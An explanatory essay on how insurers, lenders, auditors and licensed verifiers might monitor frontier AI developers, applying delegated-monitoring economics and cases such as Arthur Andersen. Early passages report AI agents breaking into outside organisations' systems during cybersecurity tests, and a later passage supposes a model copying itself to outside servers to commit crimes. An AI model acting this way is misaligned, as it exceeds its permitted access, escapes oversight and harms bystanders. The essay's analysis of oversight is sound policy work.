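# Third-party auditing of AI developers by insurers, lenders and other intermediaries

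## Who are the intermediaries, and what would they monitor?

Third-party auditing of AI developers means inspection of a company's safety and security practices by an outside organisation, on behalf of people who cannot inspect for themselves. The companies are frontier developers, the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The audits serve customers who build products on those models, investors in the firms, governments that buy from the firms and try to regulate them, and people who have never dealt with the firms but could be hurt by their models. An organisation that inspects a developer for any of these groups is a monitoring intermediary. Some intermediaries sell inspections as a service, while others, such as insurers and banks, inspect a developer before risking money on it.

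In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was running them in a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

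An outsider who wanted to know whether a developer had fixed such problems would learn little from public documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the relevant details are confidential, some for good reason, since a full account of a model's safeguards would help people who want to break them. The details also take expertise to interpret, and a developer that gives outsiders access has a large say over what they test and publish. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain from more auditing, though the point about secrecy does not depend on that.

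Investors get more information from AI developers than most outsiders do. When Anthropic registered in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it had to describe the risks to investors at length. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it wrote little about the risks to everyone else. But even investors have to take the company's word for what it discloses. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, has not vouched for the document's accuracy.

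A hospital group that wants to check a developer's safety work before buying has to hire specialists, negotiate a confidentiality agreement, persuade the developer to open its records, and repeat much of this when the model changes. The findings would be just as useful to another hospital, a bank or a ministry that had paid nothing, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first. The developer also will not open its most sensitive files to a thousand separate inspection teams. Leaving the work to one shared agent, which economists call delegated monitoring, avoids the duplication, but it saves money only if ensuring that the agent is trustworthy does not cost too much.

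### Six candidates for the job

An insurer promises to pay some of the claims against a developer and takes a premium in return. Before it agrees it wants to know how likely those claims are, and afterwards it has a reason to keep them rare. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, lists its means: it can charge a careful firm less, refuse a careless one, require a safety standard as a condition of cover, audit the policyholder, and decline a claim if the policyholder broke the terms. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market.)

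According to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, insurers are selling specialty policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, since a policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and will stake money on it. How much a policy should reassure them depends on how much the insurer could lose. The reinsurer Munich Re covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. An insurer with that limit loses the same $50 million whether an accident costs $100 million or $10 billion, so it has little reason to study the difference.

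A lender assesses whether the borrower will repay. It can raise the interest rate, refuse the loan, or add covenants, which are promises that give the lender rights, such as early repayment, if the borrower breaks them. Safety matters to a lender when an accident could bankrupt the company, but so do ordinary financial risks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* cites one from the prospectus, that slow growth against heavy fixed costs could raise the risk of default under Anthropic's financing agreements. Lenders can also rely on insurers. As Trout recounts, bank loans often require terrorism cover, and when insurers cut that cover after the attacks of September 2001, major construction projects stalled.

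A credit rating agency publishes grades of how likely borrowers are to default. It doesn't lend money itself, but a lower grade makes borrowing more expensive.

In insurance, an "underwriter" is the person or firm that decides whether to accept a risk, but in a share sale it is a bank that takes shares from the company at a discount and sells them on to investors. The discount is the bank's pay. CursDeGuvernare's *Prospectul de listare a Anthropic conține peste 90 de pagini* reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley lead Anthropic's sale together with 20 other institutions. Underwriting banks question the company before the sale because investors can sue them if the prospectus is misleading.

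As Brundage and colleagues use the term, an auditor verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its practices against standards, with secure access to non-public information. A licensed verifier, which bills call an independent verification organization, does similar work with a government's approval, checking developers against outcomes the government has set. Details vary from bill to bill, so the entries below for licensed verifiers describe a typical design.

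| Intermediary | Whom it serves | Who pays it | What it loses if it is wrong | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurer | The developer, and claimants who might otherwise go unpaid | The developer, through premiums | Claims, up to the policy limit | Change the premium, refuse cover, set conditions, contest a claim |
| Lender | Itself and its own funders | The developer, through interest | The unpaid loan | Change the interest rate, refuse, impose covenants |
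| Credit rating agency | Buyers of the developer's debt | Usually the developer | Reputation and future fees | Publish a grade and lower it |
| Share underwriter | The developer and the buyers of its shares | The sellers of the shares, through the discount | Money on unsold shares; damages if the prospectus misleads | Cut the offer price, press for disclosure, withdraw |
| Auditor | Customers, investors, boards, regulators | Usually the developer | Reputation, accreditation, sometimes damages | Publish findings, withhold a clean opinion |
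| Licensed verifier | The approving government and the public | Usually the developer | Its licence | Grant, refuse or withdraw certification |

### Capital at risk and fees

Insurers and lenders have their own capital at risk. If an insurer misjudges a developer and an accident follows, it pays, even if nobody ever learns that its inspection was sloppy. A rating agency, an auditor or a licensed verifier collects its fee either way. Clients may stop trusting it, a regulator may withdraw its licence, or a court may penalize it, but only if someone discovers the mistake.

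The fee is a bigger problem under a developer-pays arrangement, in which the inspected company chooses and pays its auditor, because a strict auditor may lose the next contract to a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, whose collapses exposed failed audits, as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are only a few frontier developers, so an auditor that specialised in them would find it hard to avoid this dependence.

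Insurers and lenders have a strong motive to monitor AI developers, but only for harms that could lose them money. An insurer loses nothing beyond the policy limit. It also loses nothing when a model does harm for which no court would hold the developer responsible, so it has no financial reason to prevent that harm. A lender can be indifferent to quite serious harm as long as the developer survives to repay the loan. An auditor paid a fee and given a broad brief can examine all of these cases, though its motive is weaker.

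The share underwriter sits between the two. It risks its own money on the shares, but usually only for days. In Anthropic's case, it looks unlikely to be left with unsold shares, because investors have reportedly ordered about six times as many as are on offer, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The remaining risk is lawsuits, which concern the disclosures in the prospectus and only indirectly how the company runs its tests.

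### What there is to inspect

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because a developer has many models at any moment, including the public one, unfinished versions, variants for particular customers, and research models that only staff use. A good result on the flagship product can be accurate but misleading if an internal model has wider permissions and weaker safeguards. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still enable the harm when other software chains many of its actions together. Findings can also become outdated, because a developer that gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter can invalidate earlier tests without changing the model itself.

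Security needs separate attention because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that define the model, can run it without the developer's safeguards. A well-defended public service is little evidence that the weights are secure, since they may be stored on internal systems with poorer protection. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

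Outsiders see least of how a developer uses its systems internally. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, where no customer could have noticed them. A developer may also keep its most dangerous systems for its own staff. Records of computing power help inspectors monitor internal use, because a large training run occupies many chips whether or not the company has announced it. A company that cannot account for its chips either has lost track of its own work or is hiding some of it.

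Finally, intermediaries would monitor how the company makes release decisions, including who can stop a release, what evidence they see, and how much pressure they are under. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has told prospective investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. Testing the model does not reveal how the company makes those calls, so an inspector needs internal records and interviews with staff, including the safety teams, who can face pressure from commercial deadlines to sign off early.

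No intermediary routinely examines all of this. Lenders read accounts and contracts. Insurers that sell AI policies often base them on simulated trials of how often a model errs. Hindustan Times calls this a de facto audit of the technology, but the trials mostly don't cover security or company decisions.

### Who bears the loss

Moral hazard is the tendency of a firm to take less care when someone else bears its losses. For example, a developer whose insurer will pay for any damage its coding agent does to customers' systems would be tempted to skip a further month of testing, because the testing would lose the developer sales and mainly save the insurer money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds that the temptation grows with the amount of cover. Insurers use inspections, conditions and deductibles (the part of each loss that stays with the policyholder) largely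 to undo this problem, which the insurance itself created. The main dispute about insurance as a form of regulation is whether these measures do more than that.

Even an uninsured firm can be careless about losses if it could never pay for them. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and its model might help cause a $200 billion disaster. A precaution that costs $30 million would cut the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. This is worthwhile for society because it removes $200 million of expected harm. But the developer can lose no more than its $20 billion, so the precaution is worth only about $20 million to the developer, which therefore doesn't take it.

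Trout notes a complication in the theory, drawn from the economist T. Randolph Beard. If a disaster bankrupts a firm, the money it spent on care would have gone to its victims anyway. A dollar of care therefore costs the firm only 1 − *p* dollars, where *p* is the chance of disaster, so a poor firm might even be too careful. This hardly matters for rare disasters, since at a chance of one in a thousand the discount on each dollar is a tenth of a cent.

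To judge which developers are judgment-proof in practice, Trout asked which could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, that many start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on whether their investors kept backing them. Anthropic's figures have changed a great deal since then. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing $131 billion on hand, more than six times the sum in Trout's test. But the company also had spending commitments of about $895.4 billion as of 30 September 2026, nearly all for computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which takes the figure from the revised prospectus. Those bills fall due over years, but an accident that frightened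 customers away would leave the company with fixed costs and shrinking revenue just as the claims arrived.

Much therefore depends on the size of the accident. Trout notes that the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, while one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. Anthropic could now pay for a loss the size of NotPetya's, but no company could pay for one the size of the pandemic's, and insurance would not cover the difference. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident.

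It also matters whether an accident harms a developer's customers or third parties, a distinction Trout makes. A customer might be harmed by acting on a chatbot's bad advice. His December 2025 example of a large third-party harm is a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The break-ins of the following summer were similar but less severe. Third-party harm can also be much more ordinary. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, and its insurance did not cover the whole sum (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

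The line between harm to customers and harm to bystanders can blur. Trout counts it as customer harm when one company's coding agent introduces a fault into another company's widely used platform, yet most of the people who lose access would be the platform's users, who bought nothing from the agent's developer. Still, customers have more bargaining power than bystanders. If they think a product is unsafe, they can pay less for it or leave, which gives the developer some reason to take care even without lawsuits. That pressure is weak where customers cannot judge safety, but bystanders cannot apply it at all. They depend on the law to make the developer pay, or on someone with power over the developer who takes their losses into account. Of the six intermediaries in the table, only the licensed verifier would have the public as its client, and only indirectly, through the government that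 approves it.

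## When is one monitor cheaper than many?

The standard theory of delegated monitoring comes from banking. Savers could lend to businesses themselves and keep the bank's margin. *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984) argues that they use a bank because it inspects borrowers on behalf of thousands of savers who could not afford to do so individually. *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1996) presents a simplified version of the model with numbers and is the easiest introduction.

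### A loan from 10,000 people

A business needs $1 million. It will turn the money into $1.4 million with probability 0.8 and into $1 million with probability 0.2, and only the owner will see the result. The business has to raise the money from 10,000 investors with $100 each, who together want an expected repayment of $1.05 million, a 5% return. If they ask for a share of the profits, the owner will report no profits and keep the cash.

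So the investors need to threaten the owner. If they can't inspect the business, their best option is a plain debt contract, under which the owner loses the business if he pays less than a fixed sum. For simplicity, Diamond assumes that closing the business destroys everything in it. The investors then get money only in the good case, so they have to demand $1.3125 million (0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05), an interest rate of 31.25%. In the bad case, an honest owner loses a business that still holds $1 million, because the investors cannot tell bad luck from theft. The expected loss if nobody monitors, S, is therefore 0.2 × $1 million = $200,000.

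An investor who had studied the business could tell the difference, and would accept $1 million when the business could pay no more. Studying it costs $200, which is K. But each of the 10,000 investors would have to spend $200 to protect $100, and together they would spend $2 million, twice the loan. So nobody studies the business, even though a single $200 study would save $200,000.

The obvious solution is to send one person on behalf of everyone. But the investors cannot see whether that person did the work, or whether he and the owner have agreed to split the money. The cost of dealing with this problem is the delegation cost, D, counted per project. With *m* investors in each project, delegated monitoring pays when

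K + D ≤ min(S, *m*K)

That is, paying for one inspection and for keeping the inspector honest must cost no more than having nobody inspect or having everybody inspect, whichever is cheaper. In the example, *m*K is $2 million and S is $200,000, so D can be as high as $199,800.

For AI, *m* is the number of customers, investors and governments that rely on a developer, K is the cost of a competent inspection, and S is the expected loss if nobody carries one out. Separate inspections by everyone who relies on the developer would cost *m*K, which is so large that the case for a single monitor depends mainly on whether it costs less than S. In Diamond's banking example, the people who make the contract also bear S, so they have a reason to pay for a monitor. But much of the loss from AI would fall on bystanders, so an inspection could be well worth its cost to society but not to anyone in a position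 to pay for it.

### Why the banker needs more than one loan

Diamond uses the same threat to keep the banker honest. The bank owes its depositors a fixed sum and closes if it pays less. With a single loan, the bank has to promise more than $1 million to give depositors their 5%, so it fails whenever the business returns only $1 million, however hard the banker worked. The expected loss from these failures is again $200,000, which cancels what the monitoring was supposed to save.

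If the bank lends to two unrelated businesses instead of one, the probability that both do badly is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If only one does badly, the profit on the good loan covers the shortfall on the other, so the bank fails 4% of the time instead of 20%. It can then lend at 18.875%, well below the 31.25% that the owner would pay without the bank.

The banker must keep some of the gain, because a banker left with nothing after any default has no reason to monitor. The bank therefore needs a profit margin large enough to leave something over after one bad loan. The banker keeps that margin when both loans go well, and on average earns about $61,000 per loan for $200 of work. Diamond puts the whole delegation cost at $140,800 per loan, though he seems to have charged each loan with the failure cost of the entire bank. Splitting that failure cost between the two loans lowers the total to about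 $100,800 per loan. Both figures are below $200,000, so delegation is cheaper.

Luck averages out over many loans, so a bank with 1,000 unrelated loans can expect close to 200 to do badly and can set its rates accordingly. If it still cannot pay its depositors, the banker almost certainly did not monitor the loans. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) explains that the depositors' threat remains, but a careful banker no longer has to fear bad luck. The excess profit also shrinks, because the banker needs less of it as an incentive. As the number of loans grows, D approaches zero and the expected rate borrowers pay approaches 5.02%, which is the investors' 5% plus the cost of one inspection.

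Diamond assumes that everyone in the model is risk-neutral. Diversification helps because it makes the results informative about the monitor's effort, so depositors can penalize the monitor for neglect without also penalizing it for bad luck.

### Groups of inspectors

*Information Reliability and a Theory of Financial Intermediation* (Ramakrishnan and Thakor, 1984) examines when people who produce information do better by forming a coalition. Its model needs only that some people know more than others and that the information meant to close the gap may be unreliable. It does not rely on savings in transaction costs, which was economists' usual explanation for such groups.

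Millon and Thakor (1985), in *Moral Hazard and Information Sharing*, studied inspectors who certify what firms are worth and whose pay depends on an imperfect later check of their work. A careful inspector can fail such a check by bad luck, and a group can spread that risk among its members. Millon and Thakor found that spreading risk does not justify forming a group unless the members also share information, even if the inspectors dislike risk and the checks are independent. One plausible reason is that pooling pay weakens effort. In a partnership of ten that splits every penalty equally, a careless member bears only a tenth of the penalty for his own mistake.

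Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors form consortia when no single organisation has all the necessary skills. If Millon and Thakor are right, a consortium gains little from dividing up the work and the fee unless its members also exchange findings. For example, a security specialist who learns that junior staff can switch off a safety filter needs to tell the colleague who is testing the filter.

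### What five developers can share

Some of a monitor's costs stay the same however many developers it inspects. It has to design tests, employ people who understand biological weapons and computer security, and maintain secure facilities. Suppose these fixed costs total $15 million a year and each developer adds $5 million. A monitor that inspects one developer then spends $20 million a year, so five separate monitors would spend $100 million. A single monitor inspecting all five developers would spend $40 million, or $8 million per developer.

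Most of the saving comes from the first few developers. Adding a second brings the cost down to $12.5 million each, while going from five to ten only brings it from $8 million to $6.5 million. So an industry of a handful of firms is large enough to get most of the benefit.

The common cost may be higher than $15 million, which would strengthen the case for sharing it. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) give a rough estimate that a government body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety. At $200,000 each, 200 employees would cost $40 million a year.

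Safety research is another cost worth sharing. Trout argues that developers do too little of it because they pay the full cost up front while much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a new safeguard costs $30 million to develop and would cut expected claims by $10 million at each of five developers. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer covering all five would save $50 million in claims. If one insurer covered three of the developers and another covered two, the larger insurer would only break even, and each might wait for the other to fund the safeguard.

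### Five developers that can fail together

An intermediary needs far more than five clients to diversify its risk. Suppose each firm has a 10% chance of a serious failure in any year. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the share of *n* firms that fails (its typical distance from 10%) is √(0.1 × 0.9 / *n*). That is about 13.4 percentage points for five firms and 1.3 for 500.

A monitor of 500 such firms should see about 50 failures a year, and if it sees 100, something is wrong with its work. With five firms, outsiders can learn very little from the record. A careful monitor would have no failures in 59% of years, and a careless one whose clients fail twice as often would still have none in 33%. If the public dismissed any monitor with two or more failures in a year, it would dismiss a careful one about once in 12 years and have only about a one-in-four chance of catching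 the careless one in any given year.

All of this assumes the failures are unrelated. If the correlation between any two firms is ρ, the standard deviation becomes √(0.09 × [1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ]). The second term does not shrink as the monitor adds clients.

| Standard deviation of the failure rate | 5 firms | 500 firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent failures | 0.134 | 0.013 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

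At a correlation of 0.5, 500 firms spread risk no better than two independent ones. For five firms, the rise from 0.134 to 0.23 can hide a big change in the worst years. The correlation would be 0.5 if, for example, a common cause made all five firms fail or survive together in half of all years, and each failed or survived independently in the other half. The chance that all five fail in the same year, which would bankrupt an insurer with only enough capital for two failures, would then rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 20.

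Correlation can also rise sharply in a crisis. Diamond (2022), in *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises*, recalls that mortgage defaults became much more correlated when house prices fell in 2008–09. Pooling many mortgages lost almost all its benefit, and securities that investors had thought safe turned out to be much riskier.

Frontier developers train their models in similar ways, hire from the same small pool of researchers and buy computing from some of the same suppliers. A flaw in a common training method or a security hole at a cloud company could therefore affect several developers at once. An insurer covering both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 would have heard of break-ins by both companies' models within a month. Two cases are too few to establish a correlation, but they don't look like independent accidents.

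Banks can partly get around this. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Diamond advises a bank with correlated loans to hedge the common risks as far as it can and hold some of its owners' capital against the rest. It should not hold too much capital, because the danger of bankruptcy makes it monitor properly. Diamond's example of a risk to hedge is interest rates. Monitoring can't change them, so bearing that risk doesn't improve the banker's incentives.

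Some common risks in AI are like that, such as a court ruling that makes every developer liable for the same practice. But a flaw in a common training method is one of the most valuable things an inspector could find. An insurer that passed that risk on would have much less reason to look for the flaw, and one that kept it might go bankrupt if it missed the flaw. I doubt this problem has a neat solution, and insurers' limited capital makes it harder.

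The more alike the developers are, the more inspection work a single monitor can reuse across them, but the less it can spread its risk by having several clients. If all five used identical safeguards, the monitor could test those safeguards once, but a fault would affect all five developers together.

Diamond blames the old American ban on interstate banking for keeping banks undiversified, which made them riskier and raised the cost of keeping them honest. Lawmakers could fix that by repealing the ban, but they can't diversify an AI monitor the same way because there are only a few frontier developers anywhere. The case for one shared AI monitor therefore rests mainly on sharing the cost of monitoring, and something other than diversification has to keep the monitor honest. Concern for its reputation might help. So might the non-profit "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues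 propose, which could withdraw accreditation, though its budget would count towards the delegation cost, D. In Diamond's model, a banker with few clients also needs a large profit margin to have a reason to monitor, and that margin would count towards D too. A government that pushed an AI insurer's premiums down to cost could therefore end up with a careless monitor.

### Scarce experts, stale findings and secrets

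The supply of qualified people, as well as money, limits how many monitors there can be. An AI auditor needs staff who understand model testing, security and corporate governance, and Brundage and colleagues count expanding the supply of auditors without lowering their quality among the most urgent problems. There may not be enough qualified people to staff five complete teams at any price. This favours one monitor, but if it employs most of those people, few outsiders will be able to judge its work.

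Diamond's banker pays K once, before the loan, and then knows the borrower. An AI inspector has to repeat the inspection because, according to Brundage and colleagues, a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Suppose the $5 million inspection is repeated every quarter. A developer with its own monitor would then pay $35 million a year, and each of five developers sharing one would pay $23 million. Sharing now saves 34%, compared with 60% when the inspection was annual, because more of the work is specific to each developer. Automated monitoring could restore some of the lost saving, since the inspector could write much of the software once and run it at every company.

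Inspecting only after something has gone wrong would be cheaper. Diamond notes that a lender who can commit to investigating only after a default expects to spend $40 rather than $200, because only a fifth of borrowers default. Brundage and colleagues include something similar in their scheme, which adds reviews after new releases and serious incidents to regular deep inspections. A lender can wait for a default because the cash is still there to count, but waiting is a poor policy when an accident can't be undone.

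Every inspector with access to a developer's secrets is another way they could leak. If each inspector has a 1% chance of leaking something important in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among 100 inspectors is 63%. This is a strong reason to have few monitors, but a weaker reason to have only one, because a monitor that kept the secrets of all five developers would be an attractive target, and one theft would expose them all. The monitor can reduce this danger by leaving the secrets at each developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only there, to a few members of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement.

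Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should carry out the most critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internals, but could leave many governance and security audits to private firms under public oversight. They compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and found that government bodies did more of the auditing where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, the authorities are heavily involved at every stage, whereas private auditors inspect the security of radio devices and the government only oversees the auditors. The study did not measure how well any of the nine regimes worked, so the pattern in what governments have chosen is only indirect evidence of what they should choose.

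### Clients who want different things

An AI monitor would often have to choose between competing interests, whereas Diamond's banker never does, because all 10,000 investors want to be repaid. Suppose the monitor finds that a model can sometimes help a user break into computer systems. A customer wants to know at once. An investor may want the developer to fix the problem quietly before the news affects the share price, and a security agency may want the details kept secret even longer. Someone who has never used the model, but whose hospital might be attacked, would probably want the developer to withdraw it until it is fixed.

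Goel and Thakor, in *Information reliability and welfare*, study a milder version of this conflict. Their credit rating agency cares about both the firms it rates, which want high grades, and the investors, who want accurate ones, so it is tempted to inflate grades, but only slightly. If the scale had hundreds of steps, the agency could raise a firm by one or two, and investors would stop believing small differences. With a few broad grades, it would have to exaggerate by at least a whole grade, which is more than it is willing to do. The agency therefore uses a crude scale that investors can trust, although an honest finer one would be more useful to them. In their model, competition between agencies can make the scale even cruder.

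An AI monitor that serves both developers and the public may drift towards simple pass marks for the same reason. A pass might be enough for an investor, but a hospital needs to know whether the model reads prescriptions reliably. Separate reports would help meet these different needs for detail. Brundage and colleagues propose full reports for boards and, in some cases, regulators, with summaries for everyone else. But separate reports can't settle whether the model should stay on sale while the developer repairs it. To decide that, the monitor needs to know whose interests come first.

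### The price of a second opinion

If a sole monitor's test misses a dangerous ability in one model, it will probably miss the same ability in the other four, and nobody else will have run a different test. The monitor could also collapse. Diamond cites Ben Bernanke's finding that bank failures in the 1930s made credit harder to get. Bernanke attributed this to the loss of institutions that could tell good borrowers from bad. Knowledge of a developer's weak points would be just as hard to replace, so a government might tolerate poor work from the only organisation that had it.

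On the earlier figures, a second monitor that inspected all five developers would cost another $40 million a year. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that one of the developers has a flaw that will lead to a disaster unless it is repaired, that each monitor misses such a flaw 20% of the time, and that developers repair whatever either monitor finds. Two monitors with unrelated methods would both miss the flaw 4% of the time. The second monitor would reduce the yearly chance of disaster by 0.8 percentage points, and would pay for itself if the disaster cost more than $5 billion. If the monitors' mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, because they had trained the same way and used similar tests, both would miss the flaw 12% of the time. The second monitor would then pay for itself only if the disaster cost more than $10 billion, roughly the cost of the NotPetya attack.

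These probabilities are guesses, but the comparison suggests that a single monitor is adequate for ordinary faults, while for catastrophic ones relying on a single monitor loses more than it saves. That counts against Trout's preference for having a single specialised insurer cover the major developers against catastrophes, at least if nobody else inspects them. It also means that a second monitor should work differently from the first, even if the two then share less of the cost.

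A cheaper option is to duplicate only part of the work. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. One team could collect the evidence, which needs the most access to secrets, while two or more groups separately designed the tests and judged the results. A government and an insurer could then reach different verdicts from the same records without each sending its own inspectors. They would still depend on the collecting team to notice when a developer had left something out.

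## Does a monitor's reputation keep it honest?

A monitor with five clients cannot prove its diligence through the law of averages, as a bank with 1,000 loans can. It might still work carefully because it wants to have clients next year. Suppose it has *n* clients and earns a yearly profit of *r* from each. It values a dollar next year at *d* dollars today, where *d* is below one because people prefer money sooner and because the monitor might not survive until next year. One lenient report would gain it a sum G. With probability *p* someone finds out, and it loses every client. Honesty then pays when

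*p* × *n* × *r* × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ G

The term *d*/(1 − *d*) converts a yearly profit into the value today of all future years' profits. When *d* is 0.9, the term equals 9, so a client who brings in $1 million a year is worth $9 million. Suppose *p* is 0.3 and the monitor would gain $20 million by lying, perhaps because the client offers it a consulting contract on the side. A monitor with five clients would lie because it would expect to lose only $13.5 million by doing so, while one with 40 clients would expect to lose $108 million and would report honestly. At these values, a monitor needs at least eight clients for honest reporting to be more profitable than lying.

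An AI monitor would probably face worse numbers than these. A lenient report is discovered only if the flaw it passed over causes visible harm and someone traces that harm to the report. If the chance of visible harm is 10% and the chance of tracing it is 50%, *p* is 0.05. Discovery can also be slow, and each year of delay multiplies the expected loss by another *d*, since the monitor keeps collecting fees in the meantime. In a young industry, *d* may also be low, because a government might take over the inspections or a big client might collapse. The table changes one figure at a time, so it doesn't show these effects combined.

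| | Expected loss with 40 clients | Expected loss with 5 clients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting figures | $108 million | $13.5 million |
| Chance of discovery 5% | $18 million | $2.3 million |
| Discovery ten years later | $38 million | $4.7 million |
| *d* of 0.7 | $28 million | $3.5 million |

Frontier developers are rich, so a monitor could charge them more, but higher fees don't help keep it honest if a developer will leave unless the report is lenient. They raise the gain from leniency as fast as the penalty. At a profit of $5 million per client, five clients put $67.5 million at stake, enough to make honesty seem profitable again, but the gain from leniency is now all the future profit from that developer, *r* × *d*/(1 − *d*). Because *r* and *d* affect the gain and the penalty equally, they cancel, and the condition for honesty becomes *p* × *n* ≥ 1. Four clients are enough when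 *p* is 0.3, but when *p* is 0.05 the monitor needs 20, far more than there are frontier developers. If all the clients would leave a strict monitor together, it would lose its whole business by being honest, and only certain discovery would deter it from leniency.

### Arthur Andersen

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen should have passed this test easily. Its revenue was about $9.3 billion in 2001, and the energy trader Enron, whose accounts it audited, had paid it $52 million the year before, more than half of that for work other than the audit. If profits were in proportion to fees, Enron accounted for about 0.6% of the firm's value, so risking the whole firm to keep Enron as a client made financial sense only if the chance of discovery was below about 0.6%.

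Andersen approved the accounts anyway, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The following June, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff had destroyed Enron documents. Its clients left, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. So the penalty was as severe as the condition assumes, but it came after Enron's shareholders had lost their money and many of its employees had lost their pensions.

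One likely reason the threat did not work is that the people who dealt with Enron were not weighing the whole firm's future. For a partner whose career rests on a single client, *n* is 1, so *p* × *n* can't reach 1 unless discovery is certain. Carl Bass, a partner in the Andersen group that advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and in 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. An AI auditor that kept a separate team at each developer would have the same weakness, however many clients it had.

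Andersen also had reason to think it could survive being caught. In June 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $7 million over misleading audit reports on the rubbish collector Waste Management in the 1990s, and most of its other clients stayed.

### When leniency brings in business

The condition assumes that clients leave a monitor once they learn that it is lenient. If the inspected party picks the inspector, clients may seek out a lenient one instead. New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less. Drivers want a pass, and a garage that fails a car may lose repair work worth far more than the test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners of failed cars were 11% less likely to return to the same garage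 the next year.

The study covers 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. For each facility, the researchers counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. On average, each additional rival was associated with a rise in the pass rate of 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on how they controlled for the type, age and mileage of the cars. Because 93% of cars pass, even the low figure means that a facility with an extra rival passes about one more in every 100 of the cars that should fail. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until about the fifth or sixth rival.

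Dense neighbourhoods might have better mechanics. To check, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a telephone company. These facilities had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours. Among the other garages, the effect was concentrated in cars from before the 2001 model year, for which the testing rules make cheating easier. New garages responded about four times as strongly as established ones. Since 40% of the new garages closed within a year, few could count on a long future, which corresponds to a low *d* in the condition.

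In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages, at least one per facility, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. That is only about 1.5% of the facilities, and garages evidently still had an incentive to be lenient. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* describes something similar after a state tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately, which looks more like lenient testing than a sudden wave of repairs.

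Some proposals for AI are structured much like the New York market. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose requiring companies to hire one of several competing licensed verifiers, which they call private regulators. They expect competition to produce better inspection methods, including automated ones that a public agency would be unlikely to build. Clark works at Anthropic, and Hadfield listed OpenAI among her affiliations, so both had ties to companies that such regulators might inspect. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Weil (2026) responds that developers will choose the most lenient verifier, so competition for their business will lower standards.

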